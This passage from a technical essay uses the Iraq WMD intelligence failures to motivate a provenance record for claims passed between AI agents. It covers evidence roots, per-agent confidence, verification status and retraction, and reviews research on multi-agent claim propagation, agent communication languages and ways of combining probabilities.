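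On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave copies of the supposed agreement to the American embassy in Rome. An INR analyst quickly became suspicious, because a companion document with the same stamp described a joint military campaign by countries that included Iraq and Iran. The CIA picked up a set at a meeting a week later and filed it in a vault. Its analysts did not ask for copies because they believed they already had the verbatim text. Although the documents would have added no new claim, examining them was the best way to test the claim the CIA already had.

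France then seemed to confirm the story. On 22 November, a French official told the State Department that France had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. On 4 March 2003, the American government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had received the documents in February and found that they were forged. They contained wrong titles for officials, faked signatures and a date labelled Wednesday that was actually a Friday. The IAEA's director told the Security Council about the forgeries on 7 March, and the CIA concurred four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The table lists what had looked like support for the claim.

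| Apparent support | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three CIA reports, 2001–2002 | One foreign service, drawing on the forged documents |
| Documents from the Italian journalist, October 2002 | The forgeries themselves |
| French statement, November 2002 | An initial assessment based on the same forgeries |
| Former prime minister's account, 2002 | A separate witness, but to a meeting that did not discuss uranium |
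| US Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, November 2002 | A separate report; an American inspector saw what appeared to be cotton bales |
| British government paper, September 2002 | Separate sources, by the British account, which the United States could not confirm |

Some analysts doubted the claim throughout, but their doubts became separated from it. INR called the claim "highly dubious" in a dissent for the NIE. While changing the layout, staff accidentally moved the dissent to a passage on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages away. In December 2002, an INR analyst asked the State Department to insert the word "reported" before "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" in a public fact sheet. The request came too late, and the department published the sentence without the word.

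The most famous version of the claim came in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, when President Bush said that "the British government has learned" that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The previous October, the CIA had persuaded the White House to drop a similar line from another speech, saying that the evidence was weak and the British had exaggerated. In January, a CIA official and a White House official agreed to cite the British paper because it was already public. Both told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had not discussed whether the information was credible. CIA analysts told the committee that at the time they still thought Iraq was probably seeking uranium. The British attribution was accurate, but listeners could not tell from it that the CIA had earlier raised objections.

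The retraction was again only partial. The CIA recalled its three reports in April 2003. In June it told its director, in a memorandum it did not distribute outside the agency, that the remaining evidence was too thin to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. That same month, military intelligence was still citing the Navy's warehouse report to the Pentagon as evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium.

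### The British defence

The British claim that Iraq sought uranium could be correct even though the documents were forged. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, called the claim well-founded. Butler argued that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, that Britain had intelligence from several sources that they went to acquire uranium, and that the British government had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. Britain also did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so the assessment could not have depended on them.

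The logic is sound because when a root turns out to be false, only the reports that descend from it lose their support. Discarding every report on Niger because of the forgeries would be the opposite error to double-counting. But outsiders could not check the British sources, or find out whether those sources had drawn on the forger's work without mentioning the documents. The Iraq Survey Group's findings make a serious effort to buy uranium look less likely in hindsight, though they don't show that the British assessment was unreasonable in 2002.

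### How protecting a source hides a common root

Agencies conceal their sources for good reasons. In January 2003, CIA officers warned that if Curveball's identity were revealed, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. But a description vague enough to protect one source often fits several others. The CIA's Niger reports did not name the foreign service behind them, so a reader could not tell from the text alone whether they came from one service or three. BASIC (2018), a security think tank, argues that the CIA's failure to pass on what it knew kept the uranium claim in circulation, and that British and American agencies concealed information from each other.

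A code name solves part of the problem by letting analysts see that two reports share a source without learning who the source is. The name "Curveball" could do this within the American agencies, but it would not have helped if another country had given the same man a different name. With the Niger documents, French and American officials would have needed to compare their copies or use a common label for them.

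### Layers of judgment

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence uses the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without substantial new reporting. The committee considers layering legitimate if each assessment carries forward the uncertainty of the judgments it builds on, but the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) often failed to do this.

The chemical weapons estimate had at least three layers of judgment. Analysts first judged that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They then judged from the presence of such a truck that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That was a main basis for judging that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Readers of the National Intelligence Estimate saw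 the last judgment but could not tell how much of it depended on the truck.

Suppose a conclusion rests entirely on three steps, and each has a 0.80 probability of being right if the step before it is right. The probability that all three are right is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.51. If each analyst treats the previous step as settled, the last one will report 0.80, which is too high. These figures are illustrative, since the agencies gave no probabilities for their steps.

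The underlying satellite evidence was also weaker than it looked. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, but the analysts did not know the extent of the change. When they saw more activity in the pictures, they concluded that Iraq was doing more, although much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. A record of where an observation came from therefore needs to include how closely the subject was being watched.

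Layering also linked subjects that readers would assume were separate. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that the chemical weapons team had been drifting towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports then reversed that drift, because the team reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Readers who took the NIE's biological and chemical judgments as support for each other were therefore partly counting Curveball twice.

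### Why repetition persuades people

The Commission noticed a milder form of the problem in the president's daily briefings. A steady run of articles on one subject gave the impression of confirming evidence even when the reports all had the same source. Experiments suggest that this effect has little to do with intelligence work in particular.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied how people use overlapping information. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In the main task, they saw one signal directly, plus three messages that each averaged that signal with a new one. If the first signal is 10 and the three new ones are all 50, the participant sees 10, 30, 30 and 30. A participant who works out the four original signals and averages them gets 40, while one who averages the four numbers shown gets 25, because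 the first signal is counted four times.

Enke and Zimmermann measured the error on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median among 47 participants was 0.68, equivalent to answering about 30 in the example. Another 47 participants received the signals separately, and their median was 0.05, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Higher stakes made little difference, with a median of 0.65 in a version where average earnings were nearly twice as high. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00.

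Most participants could do the calculation but approached it in the wrong way. Enke and Zimmermann report that directing their attention to the overlap and the underlying signals had large effects. This is encouraging for message design, since a message can point out the overlap, but overlap is far harder to trace in intelligence work than in the laboratory.

A network can amplify the error. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) present a mathematical model of people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In the model, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. For example, suppose three people are equally well informed, and the middle one talks to both others, who never talk to each other. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own view and the views they hear.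 The group eventually agrees, but the middle person's original opinion has a weight of 3/7 (43%) in the result, and the others' opinions have 2/7 each. If everyone allowed properly for repetition, each opinion would have a weight of one third.

People also seem to give too little weight to where agreement comes from. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which several accounts draw on independent primary sources, with a false one, in which they all rely on the same source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both. This could be partly reasonable, because if four journalists each choose to rely on the same expert, their choices may be some evidence that the expert is reliable. But it is hard to see why that should normally count for as much as three more experts with evidence of their own.

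In a later study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts. Almost all of them moved their beliefs towards a consensus when there was one. Saoirse Connor Desai's team at the University of New South Wales may have a partial remedy. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports that the team found a way to keep people from being misled by a false consensus.

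### Four requirements for agent messages

The failures over Iraq suggest four things that a message protocol should require:

1. Every report identifies its evidence root, using a code if the root must stay secret. France and the United States took more than three months to discover that they had relied on the same Niger documents.
2. A doubt stays attached to the claim it qualifies, including in summaries. INR's dissent on Niger was in the NIE, but about 60 pages from the claim.
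3. A message marks each claim as an observation or an inference, and an inference lists the claims it depends on. Readers of the chemical weapons estimate could not see that it rested partly on a tanker truck.
4. A retraction reaches every copy of a report and everything built on it. The notice about the Iraqi National Congress source did neither, and his information ended up in Powell's speech nine months later.

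## Writing the message record and the rules for passing it on

A message record is a set of labelled fields sent with a claim. In the factory case, agent B sent agent D only the words "the factory has stopped production". With a record attached, D would also have received the name of the article, A's figure of 0.70 and a statement that nobody had checked the claim.

The closest published design comes from Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*. Each important statement by an agent gets an identifier, the agent's name, a time and one of four types: measurement, inference, analogy with a known case, or citation. Software compares the statement with its source and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Kadaboina mainly wants auditors to be able to repeat the check later. The record has no confidence figure, which an agent needs if it has to choose a supplier today.

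### Six fields and their cost

| Field | Failure it prevents | Tokens (rough) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: one statement, with an identifier | Confidence in one statement moves to another | 15 | Splitting prose into single statements |
| Evidence roots | Circular reporting | 30 per root | Finding out where a source got its story |
| Steps: observed, quoted, summarised or inferred | An inference passes for an observation | 10 per step | Little, if software logs the steps |
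| Asserted confidence: one signed entry per agent | A relay's firm wording replaces an earlier doubt | 15 per agent | Forming a view, or writing "not assessed" |
| Verification status, with checker and method | Silence passes for a check | 5 if unchecked, 30 per check | None for "unchecked"; a real check may take a telephone call |
| Time | Old news passes for current news | 10 per date | Little |

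A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, is about three-quarters of an English word. The lengths are estimates for the factory claim and exclude the signatures, which a model never needs to read. With two dates, A's record is about 95 tokens long.

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured the cost of something close to the roots field. A model built a database from 300 medical abstracts and listed the evidence for each item as it wrote it. These lists, or "receipts", made up 38% of the model's output when it merged two names for the same thing and 52% when it wrote a summary. They cost about $0.30 for the whole database. A list of evidence can therefore more than double the length of a message and still be cheap, at least for a few hundred documents.

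The claim field holds a single statement because A's note contained two with different probabilities. A read the article, so "The journal reports a stoppage" is almost certain, but "The factory has stopped production" has a probability of 0.70. If one record covers both, a reader can easily apply the near-certainty of the first to the second.

Choudhary found a similar problem with summaries. When the model gave one list of evidence for a whole summary, using that list to decide whether the summary should survive the loss of a source gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. A source that supported one sentence appeared to support all of them. With a separate list for each sentence, the model was right 100% of the time in one test and 88% in another. The summaries also changed, from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7, which some readers may not want.

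Roots help only if agents identify the same root in the same way. Kadaboina's records include a digest, a short code that software computes from a source's exact contents. Two agents that read the same file get the same digest, and a later reader can tell whether the file has changed. But changing even one character changes the digest, so the web page that copied the journal's article would still look like a separate source.

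The confidence field needs an entry for each agent because, with a single figure, B would have to either overwrite A's confidence or leave out its own. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents in which each record has a source, links to the records it derives from, a period of validity and the writer's confidence. Those records hold most of the same information as the message record here, but a summary in *MemTX* is a new record with its own confidence figure, so a reader who wanted A's figure would have to follow the link back.

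A verification entry must name the exact claim somebody checked. If a clerk opens the link and finds that the article does report a stoppage, the clerk has checked what the journal reported, but nobody has yet checked the factory. Kadaboina's test for citations has the same limit because it passes any faithful excerpt, even one from a source that is wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agent systems, lists five things that current systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left evidence out.

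The record should also include failed checks. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) stores the claims it rejects as well as those it accepts, and returns the reason when it cannot retrieve a source. Without a record of that failure, the next agent might try the same dead link again. Kadaboina allows a claim to reach a final verification state only once, which suits a fixed document. But a factory can stop on Monday and restart on Thursday, so a list of dated checks works better here.

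### Rules for passing a claim on

1. A relay keeps all earlier confidence entries and adds its own beside them.
2. Passing a claim on never raises its verification status. Only a new check can do that.
3. An inference is a new claim, and it lists its premises.
4. Roots accumulate. An inference has all the roots of its premises.
5. A retraction reaches every claim that descends from the retracted one.
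6. Agents write out "unknown", "not assessed" and "unchecked" instead of leaving a field blank.

The third rule applies to some sentences that look like summaries. If B shortens A's note to "the factory has stopped production", the claim is the same, but if B writes "the factory has closed down", it has inferred something new, and A's 0.70 no longer applies. A new inference starts as "unchecked" even if somebody has checked all its premises, because the reasoning could still be wrong.

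Records grow under the first and fourth rules. Ten relays would add about 150 tokens of confidence entries, and an inference from 50 documents would need about 1,500 tokens to list its roots alone. Software can store a long list once and send a reference to it, as long as the receiver can open the reference.

The sixth rule addresses a problem that blanks caused in Choudhary's own experiment. A program saved a usage-limit notice as if it were the model's answer, then reused it for 1,123 requests. Two databases had nothing extracted, though their summary statistics looked normal. Choudhary later found that the program had also saved 13 content-filter refusals as answers and read each one as an empty result. An agent that finds no source should record that, so that nobody mistakes a program crash for a search that found nothing.

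### The factory claim over three hops

Suppose B passes A's claim to D, and D already knows from a stock count that the warehouse holds four weeks of parts. D infers that the assembly line will run short in April and warns agent E, which plans production. In the table, F1 to F3 are claims and R1 and R2 are roots.

| Field | Hop 1: A to B | Hop 2: B to D | Hop 3: D to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | F1: the factory has stopped production | F1 | F2: the assembly line will run short of parts in April |
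| Evidence roots | R1: journal article, 2 March | R1 | R1; R2: stock count, 1 March |
| Steps | A quoted R1 | A quoted R1; B summarised A's note | D inferred F2 from F1 and F3 (the warehouse holds four weeks of parts) |
| Asserted confidence | A: 0.70 | A: 0.70; B: not assessed | F2: D 0.63. F1: A 0.70, B not assessed, D 0.70 |
| Verification status | Unchecked | Unchecked | F2: unchecked. F1: unchecked. F3: checked by a clerk's second count |
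| Time of latest entry | 3 March, 09:00 | 3 March, 09:10 | 3 March, 10:00 |

D assumes that a stoppage would cause a shortage 90% of the time and that nothing else would cause one, so its figure for the shortage is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. E can see that the warning depends on one unchecked article, and that calling the factory would be more useful than counting the stock a third time.

B can still write a blunt covering sentence. D no longer has to guess B's confidence from the wording, because the message record lists "not assessed" beside B's name.

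Agent C's message is harder to handle because C found a web page that repeats the story without naming the journal. C's record lists the page as root R3 and gives the page's source as "unknown". D can't tell from this that R3 is a copy of R1, but it can see that nobody has established that the two are independent. If C compares the texts and finds identical paragraphs, it adds a step stating that R3 quotes R1. R3 is then no longer a root, and all three messages lead back to the journal.

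### After the journal withdraws its story

On 6 March, the journal withdraws its article. Software can now search for every claim that descends from R1, but it shouldn't delete them all, since some may have other support. Choudhary's method stores alternative sets of evidence for each claim, S₁, S₂ and so on, each sufficient on its own. W is the set of everything that sources have withdrawn, which here is only R1. A claim survives when at least one of its evidence sets has no item in common with W.

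| Claim | Sets of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1: the factory has stopped | {R1}; {R3, R1} | Unsupported |
| F3: four weeks of parts | {R2} | Still supported |
| F2: shortage in April | {R1, R2}; {R3, R1, R2} | Unsupported |

If C had not discovered the copying, the second set for F1 would be just {R3}, and the stoppage claim would still be supported by a page that copied the withdrawn article. Li and colleagues point out the same limit in their system, which can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to look for missing links, in which one model proposes pairs of statements that might conflict and another examines each pair, but this method isn't guaranteed to find every hidden dependency.

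If the manufacturer had telephoned the factory on 5 March and the manager had confirmed the stoppage, the call would be a new root, R4. F1 would still be supported because {R4} doesn't contain R1. A plain list, "R1, R4", wouldn't show this, because the reader couldn't tell whether the claim needs both roots or only one.

An "unsupported" claim may still be true. *REMM* (2026), which describes a memory for robots, gives the example of a robot that has concluded from two records that an object is in a certain place. If the robot withdraws the record that the object is in a bowl, it no longer knows where the object is and has to look again. D should likewise remove the article's effect and return to its starting probability, which is 0.50 if D began at even odds, or 0.05 if factories like this one are idle one week in twenty. If the journal also reports that its correspondent has now seen the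 factory running, that is a new claim with its own root, and it should lower D's probability below the starting value.

The old entries stay in the record, including A's 0.70, with a note that R1 is no longer valid. In *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal treatment of retraction, an agent's honesty depends on what it believed when it spoke, so a sincere mistake never becomes a lie. Anyone reviewing A's conduct therefore needs to see what information A had on 3 March.

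E may already have acted on the warning. The system Li and colleagues describe handles each kind of descendant differently. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside so that agents can rebuild them from the surviving sources, and logs an obligation to undo reversible actions. For an irreversible action, such as a refund that has gone out, it records that the damage has escaped.

Choudhary tested this kind of clean-up with real retractions, using the 61 of the 300 medical abstracts that came from withdrawn papers. Before clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that the model would not have produced without the withdrawn papers. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers, as current systems do, lowered this to 28.0%. Following the receipts lowered it to 0.8% and took milliseconds, with no model calls. Deleting everything that mentioned a withdrawn source lowered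 it to zero but also removed some sound material.

Rebuilding the database from scratch was no substitute, because it could not separate the effect of the retractions from the ordinary variation between builds. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the withdrawn papers changed only 6,248. These results are limited because Choudhary tested whether the model would still write an item without the withdrawn source, and a model can sometimes write an item from memory when no remaining source supports it.

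A correct status is useful only if agents see it. The American notice calling the Iraqi National Congress source a fabricator failed because nobody had attached it to his report, and shared memories for agents can fail in a similar way. In the tests in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent followed a revoked record and took an unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs (43.7%). A reviewing agent's own search returned the same revoked record every time, so its review wasn't an independent check. Filtering revoked records out of every memory read reduced the unsafe runs to zero.

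Models told about a withdrawal may drop conclusions that still hold, which is a reason not to let them work out the consequences themselves, even though that would be simpler. In one task from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), a candidate wins because of a priority rule but sometimes also has the highest score. After the priority is withdrawn, the candidate with the highest score should win. Ten open models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason for it. A short written explanation before the answer raised the lower figure to 74.5%, while instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points on average across four tasks.

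### When the agents copy the record themselves

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) is the most direct test of attaching provenance to claims. The test used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a public collection for testing fact-checkers. Each claim passed through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although none of them could verify anything. Some chains used one model throughout, while the mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. All five were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than today's leading systems.

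In the text-only runs, an agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the provenance runs, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them with the claim. The table shows how often the output kept the original claim's meaning and how often an agent returned the whole record correctly.

| Percentage of outputs | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
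|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning: mixed, text only | 93.5 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 41.6 | 31.3 |
| Same meaning: mixed, with provenance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Same meaning: single model, text only | 74.7 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Same meaning: single model, with provenance | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Complete record: mixed | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 64.6 | 99.9 |
| Complete record: single model | 90.5 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

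The agents with provenance preserved meaning much better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to provenance. These agents also had a different prompt and a different output format, with labelled fields that included one for the claim. A model given a claim in one field and required to fill in a matching one may simply copy it. The results look a lot like copying, because the average change in meaning over the first three stages of the mixed chain was 0.000 on Cao and Dou's scale, and a model that was rewriting sentences would normally change their meaning a little.

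A useful control would have given the agents the same labelled form with the claim but no source, status or history. If the claims had survived just as well, the form alone would have been enough to preserve them. Cao and Dou did not run that comparison, and they list testing the separate parts of their framework as future work.

Another problem is that the models always ran in the same order. In the mixed text-only chain, the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79.3% to 41.6% at stage four, which was Mistral's position. Mistral also had the worst score for returning the record. Mistral may relay text poorly, or the fourth position may be difficult, perhaps because of what the earlier models had done to the text. Results from a single order can't separate these explanations.

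The 99.9% for complete records at stage five measures only whether Granite returned what it had received, so a chain could lose part of its record at stage four and still pass at stage five. A chain is intact only if it passes all five stages. The mixed chain's figures imply that between 64.2% and 64.6% of chains did. For the single-model chains, multiplying the five rates gives an estimate of about 60%, assuming failures at different stages are unrelated.

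### Let software carry the record

A relay should copy each claim exactly, and ordinary software does this perfectly. If the labelled form explains Cao and Dou's results, software can give the same benefit without the failures at stage four. If the provenance itself made the models more careful, they can still read it while a program keeps the authoritative copy. Either way, it makes little sense for a model to retype the record at every hop, since Hu found that ordinary summarising can drop an "unverified" mark.

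A model would write its message in normal prose and refer to claims by their identifiers. The program around the model would attach each claim's record, copy the old entries unchanged, add the time, combine the lists of roots and apply any retractions. It would also reject a message that raised a claim's verification status without naming a new check. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a business system with a similar division of work, in which code determines which source-backed claims the system may state as fact, and the model only helps to phrase the answer.

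The model still has to fill in some fields. It states its own confidence and, when it infers something, names the premises it used. It can get those wrong. Choudhary checks by deleting the evidence that comes from a withdrawn source, showing the model only what remains, and asking five times whether it would still reach the conclusion. If it never does, the remaining evidence was not enough, regardless of which premises the model listed.

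Kadaboina puts the record in the structured fields of an MCP tool result and has A2A agents declare support for it on their agent cards. Software that doesn't recognise the fields ignores them, which makes adoption easier but leaves the receiver with only the sentence. When an agent's card doesn't list support, the sender should put the main doubt in the sentence, as in "one trade journal reports, without confirmation, that the factory has stopped production".

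### W3C PROV

Designers can base the provenance fields on *PROV-DM*, a general model of provenance published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. In *PROV-DM*, an entity is a thing such as a document, an activity is something that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for them. The journal's article would be an entity, A's reading of it an activity, and A's note a second entity derived from the first.

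PROV has special kinds of derivation for quotations, revisions and primary sources. The journal's article might not count as a primary source, because W3C reserves the term for something produced by an agent with direct experience of the subject. The article would qualify if its correspondent had stood at the factory gate, but not if the journal had only repeated a rumour. In that case, the record should list the rumour's origin as "unknown".

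Another useful feature is the bundle, a named set of provenance statements that can have its own provenance. C could be wrong that the web page copied the journal, so D should know who made that claim and when, which a bundle can record.

PROV has no built-in type or relation for confidence or verification status, although developers can add their own attributes. A derivation also doesn't show that one text supports another. A rebuttal of the journal's article derives from the article as much as A's note does. PROV can mark the withdrawn article as no longer valid, but it doesn't supply the rule that F1 and F2 then lose their support. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to the work of AI agents, and PROV's existing "agent" category is a natural starting point for this.

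### KQML and FIPA-ACL

By contrast, the older languages for software agents describe what a speaker is doing with a statement, but not where it came from. *KQML* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) presents one such language as part of an American research programme on sharing knowledge between computer systems. The language's message types, such as "ask" and "tell", "express an attitude regarding the content" (Labrou and Finin, 1997, *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*).

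FIPA-ACL, KQML's successor, defines these attitudes exactly, but its definitions fit relayed messages badly. Under the 2002 rules of FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an agent may "inform" another of a claim only if the sender believes it. B has formed no view on the factory, so it could not properly use "inform" to pass on A's message. "Confirm" requires the sender to believe the claim and to think that the receiver is unsure of it, but it doesn't require new evidence. If C believed the web page, it could correctly say that the page "confirms" the stoppage.

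In the ordinary form of FIPA's "proxy" message, B must believe a claim before passing it on as its own statement. In a weaker form, B only reports that A wants D to be informed. The weaker form is close to the first forwarding rule, since the assertion remains A's. With FIPA's "propagate" message, however, each agent that forwards it replaces the previous sender's name with its own, even on the message inside. After two hops, the receiver can no longer tell from the sender fields which agent made the original statement.

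Withdrawing a claim is also awkward. FIPA's "cancel" applies to requests for action, and "disconfirm" asserts that the claim is false. The journal may want to do neither if it has only found that its correspondent never visited the factory. KQML has a message type called "untell", according to Agent Communications Vault's *KQML*, a summary of the 1994 paper. Judging only by its name, it may be closer to what the journal needs.

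Both languages define messages by what the speaker believes and intends, which a receiver can't observe. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) contrasts this with a later approach that defines a message by the public commitments it creates. A signed confidence entry suits the later approach because D can see that A signed 0.70 and compare that figure with what happened, even though D can't find out what A believed about the factory.

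## Deciding what the confidence figure means

Agent A's entry in the message record gives the stoppage a probability of 0.70. Agent D can't use that figure properly until it knows what odds A started from, because the journal's article would move an agent from even odds to a probability of 0.70, but from odds of 1:19 to only 0.11. A could have sent any of four things instead of a bare number.

| What A sends | In the factory case | Main weakness |
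|---|---|---|
| A final probability | 0.70 | It includes A's starting odds, which D may not share |
| A likelihood ratio for A's own new evidence | 7/3 | Nobody can score it against what happened without also choosing starting odds |
| A verbal grade | "Possibly true" | Samet's captains put this phrase anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Only the facts | The journal reported a stoppage, and such reports are right 70% of the time | D has to do the assessment itself |

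Whichever A chooses, the record has to state what the figure refers to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to give, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed, whereas earlier work asked for the probability that the current step was correct. The two probabilities can differ widely. If an agent gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, it gets both right between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on how often it makes both mistakes in the same run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that good calibration on each step doesn't guarantee good calibration on the whole task. In the message record, a confidence figure should refer only to the claim it is attached to.

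### Why final probabilities combine badly

Suppose two agents both start with a probability of 0.20 that the factory has stopped. Each finds a separate piece of evidence and reports 0.50. The obvious way to combine the reports is to average them, which gives 0.50.

Averaging the two agents' confidence figures gives 0.50, which is much too low if their evidence is independent. Each agent started at odds of 1:4 and ended at 1:1, so each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should multiply the starting odds by 4 twice, which gives 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 0.80. Averaging would have been right if both agents had read the same article.

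Multiplying the reported odds sounds closer to Bayes' rule, but it gives 1 × 1 = 1, which is 0.50 again. Each report already includes the starting odds of 1:4, so the product includes them twice. The fix is to divide out the extra copies. For n agents with reported odds O₁ to Oₙ and shared starting odds O₀:

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

Here that is (1 × 1) / (1/4) = 4, as it should be. Robert Bordley published this rule in 1982.

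To use the formula, D must know the starting odds and that every agent used the same ones. D must also have grounds for treating the agents' new evidence as independent. A mistake about the starting point can change the result substantially. If D wrongly assumes that the two agents started at 0.10, it gets 0.90, and if it assumes 0.50, it gets 0.50. The error compounds with more agents, because the formula divides by the starting odds n − 1 times. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) avoids the question by assuming that every answer is equally likely at the start, which is fine for some quizzes but would give the wrong answer here. The formula also fails if an agent reports exactly 0 or 1.

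If the senders report likelihood ratios, D multiplies its own starting odds by each ratio, and the senders' own starting odds don't matter. The ratios still need a discount if the evidence overlaps. But a ratio is harder to check later because it isn't a forecast.

A sensible compromise is to include both the starting and final probabilities in each confidence entry. D can recover the ratio by dividing the final odds by the starting odds, and can still compare the final probability with what happened. This adds one number to each entry.

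### Sending probabilities or sending facts

All of this assumes that a probability captures what matters about the evidence, but sometimes it captures none of it. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent will correctly report a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it saw. Combining the two facts would settle the question, but no formula can settle it from the two probabilities.

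The example comes from Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, who compared the two kinds of message in November. They used artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer:

- In monitoring, three agents each have a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of one shared inspection. They have to judge whether a machine is faulty.
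- In compatibility, one agent knows a customer's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature, and another knows the product's specifications.
- In lookup, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual with 16 or 64 entries, each of which says whether the machine needs service.

The table gives results for two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, when messages were limited to 64 tokens in total. The monitoring score is log loss, which penalises an agent for giving a low probability to what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 0.50 scores 0.693.

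| Task | Probabilities, combined with the formula above | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (log loss) | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Compatibility (correct) | 44 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Lookup (correct) | 52 of 100 | 74 of 100, or 100 of 100 if the agent with the code asks first |

In monitoring, 0.440 is the best score possible. Averaging the probabilities scored 0.514, and multiplying the odds without correction scored 0.560 because it counts the shared inspection three times. The correction made no difference when the inspection was no better than a coin toss, but when the inspection was right 75% of the time, the corrected rule scored 0.398 and the uncorrected rule scored 0.638, nearly as bad as always answering 0.50.

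The probability reports didn't even save space. They took about 34 tokens and four model calls, compared with 24 tokens and one call for the three sensor readings. But sensor readings are unusually short, and a probability report would be shorter than a long article.

Sending facts worked less well when models mishandled them or left out ones that mattered. In the monitoring task, a small Gemma model received all the readings but gave invalid answers in three of 32 cases, so probability reports scored better with that model. When the larger Qwen model received a complete manual of 1,024 entries in a compact code, it answered only 22 of 25 lookup questions correctly, but it got all 25 right with more room to reason. When agents took turns choosing what to send in the compatibility task, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 60 to 53, and a needed fact was missing every time it answered incorrectly.

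Sending facts is therefore better when they are short or matter mainly in combination. Sending a probability is more useful when each agent has separate evidence that is too long or too secret to share, or that takes expertise to interpret.

### The LLM Delegate Protocol

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the LLM Delegate Protocol, published in March, in which each result includes the names of the agent and model that produced it. Each result also has a confidence score, such as 0.84, labelled "self-report", and a verification field that records whether a check took place and whether the result passed. The result doesn't include a list of evidence roots or the name of the checker.

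Prakash tested these fields on 15 tasks in which a model had to combine answers from three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results from 1 to 10. The average was 7.85 with no provenance and 7.65 with accurate provenance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average was 6.85 in a third condition, which Prakash calls "noisy", where one agent's answer had a confidence of 0.99 and was falsely marked as verified.

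A full point is a large drop on a scale of 10, but the evidence for it is weak. Scores varied a lot between tasks, with standard deviations of 1.84 and 2.66, and Prakash gives no significance test for this comparison. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the drop is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Prakash concludes that self-reported confidence without verification is worse than no confidence figure at all. The experiment can't establish that, because it changed the confidence figure and the verification mark together, and the false mark may have misled the model more than the 0.99 did. If so, a verification field is dangerous when anyone can write "passed" in it, which is a good reason to require the checker's name and method.

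### How well current models judge themselves

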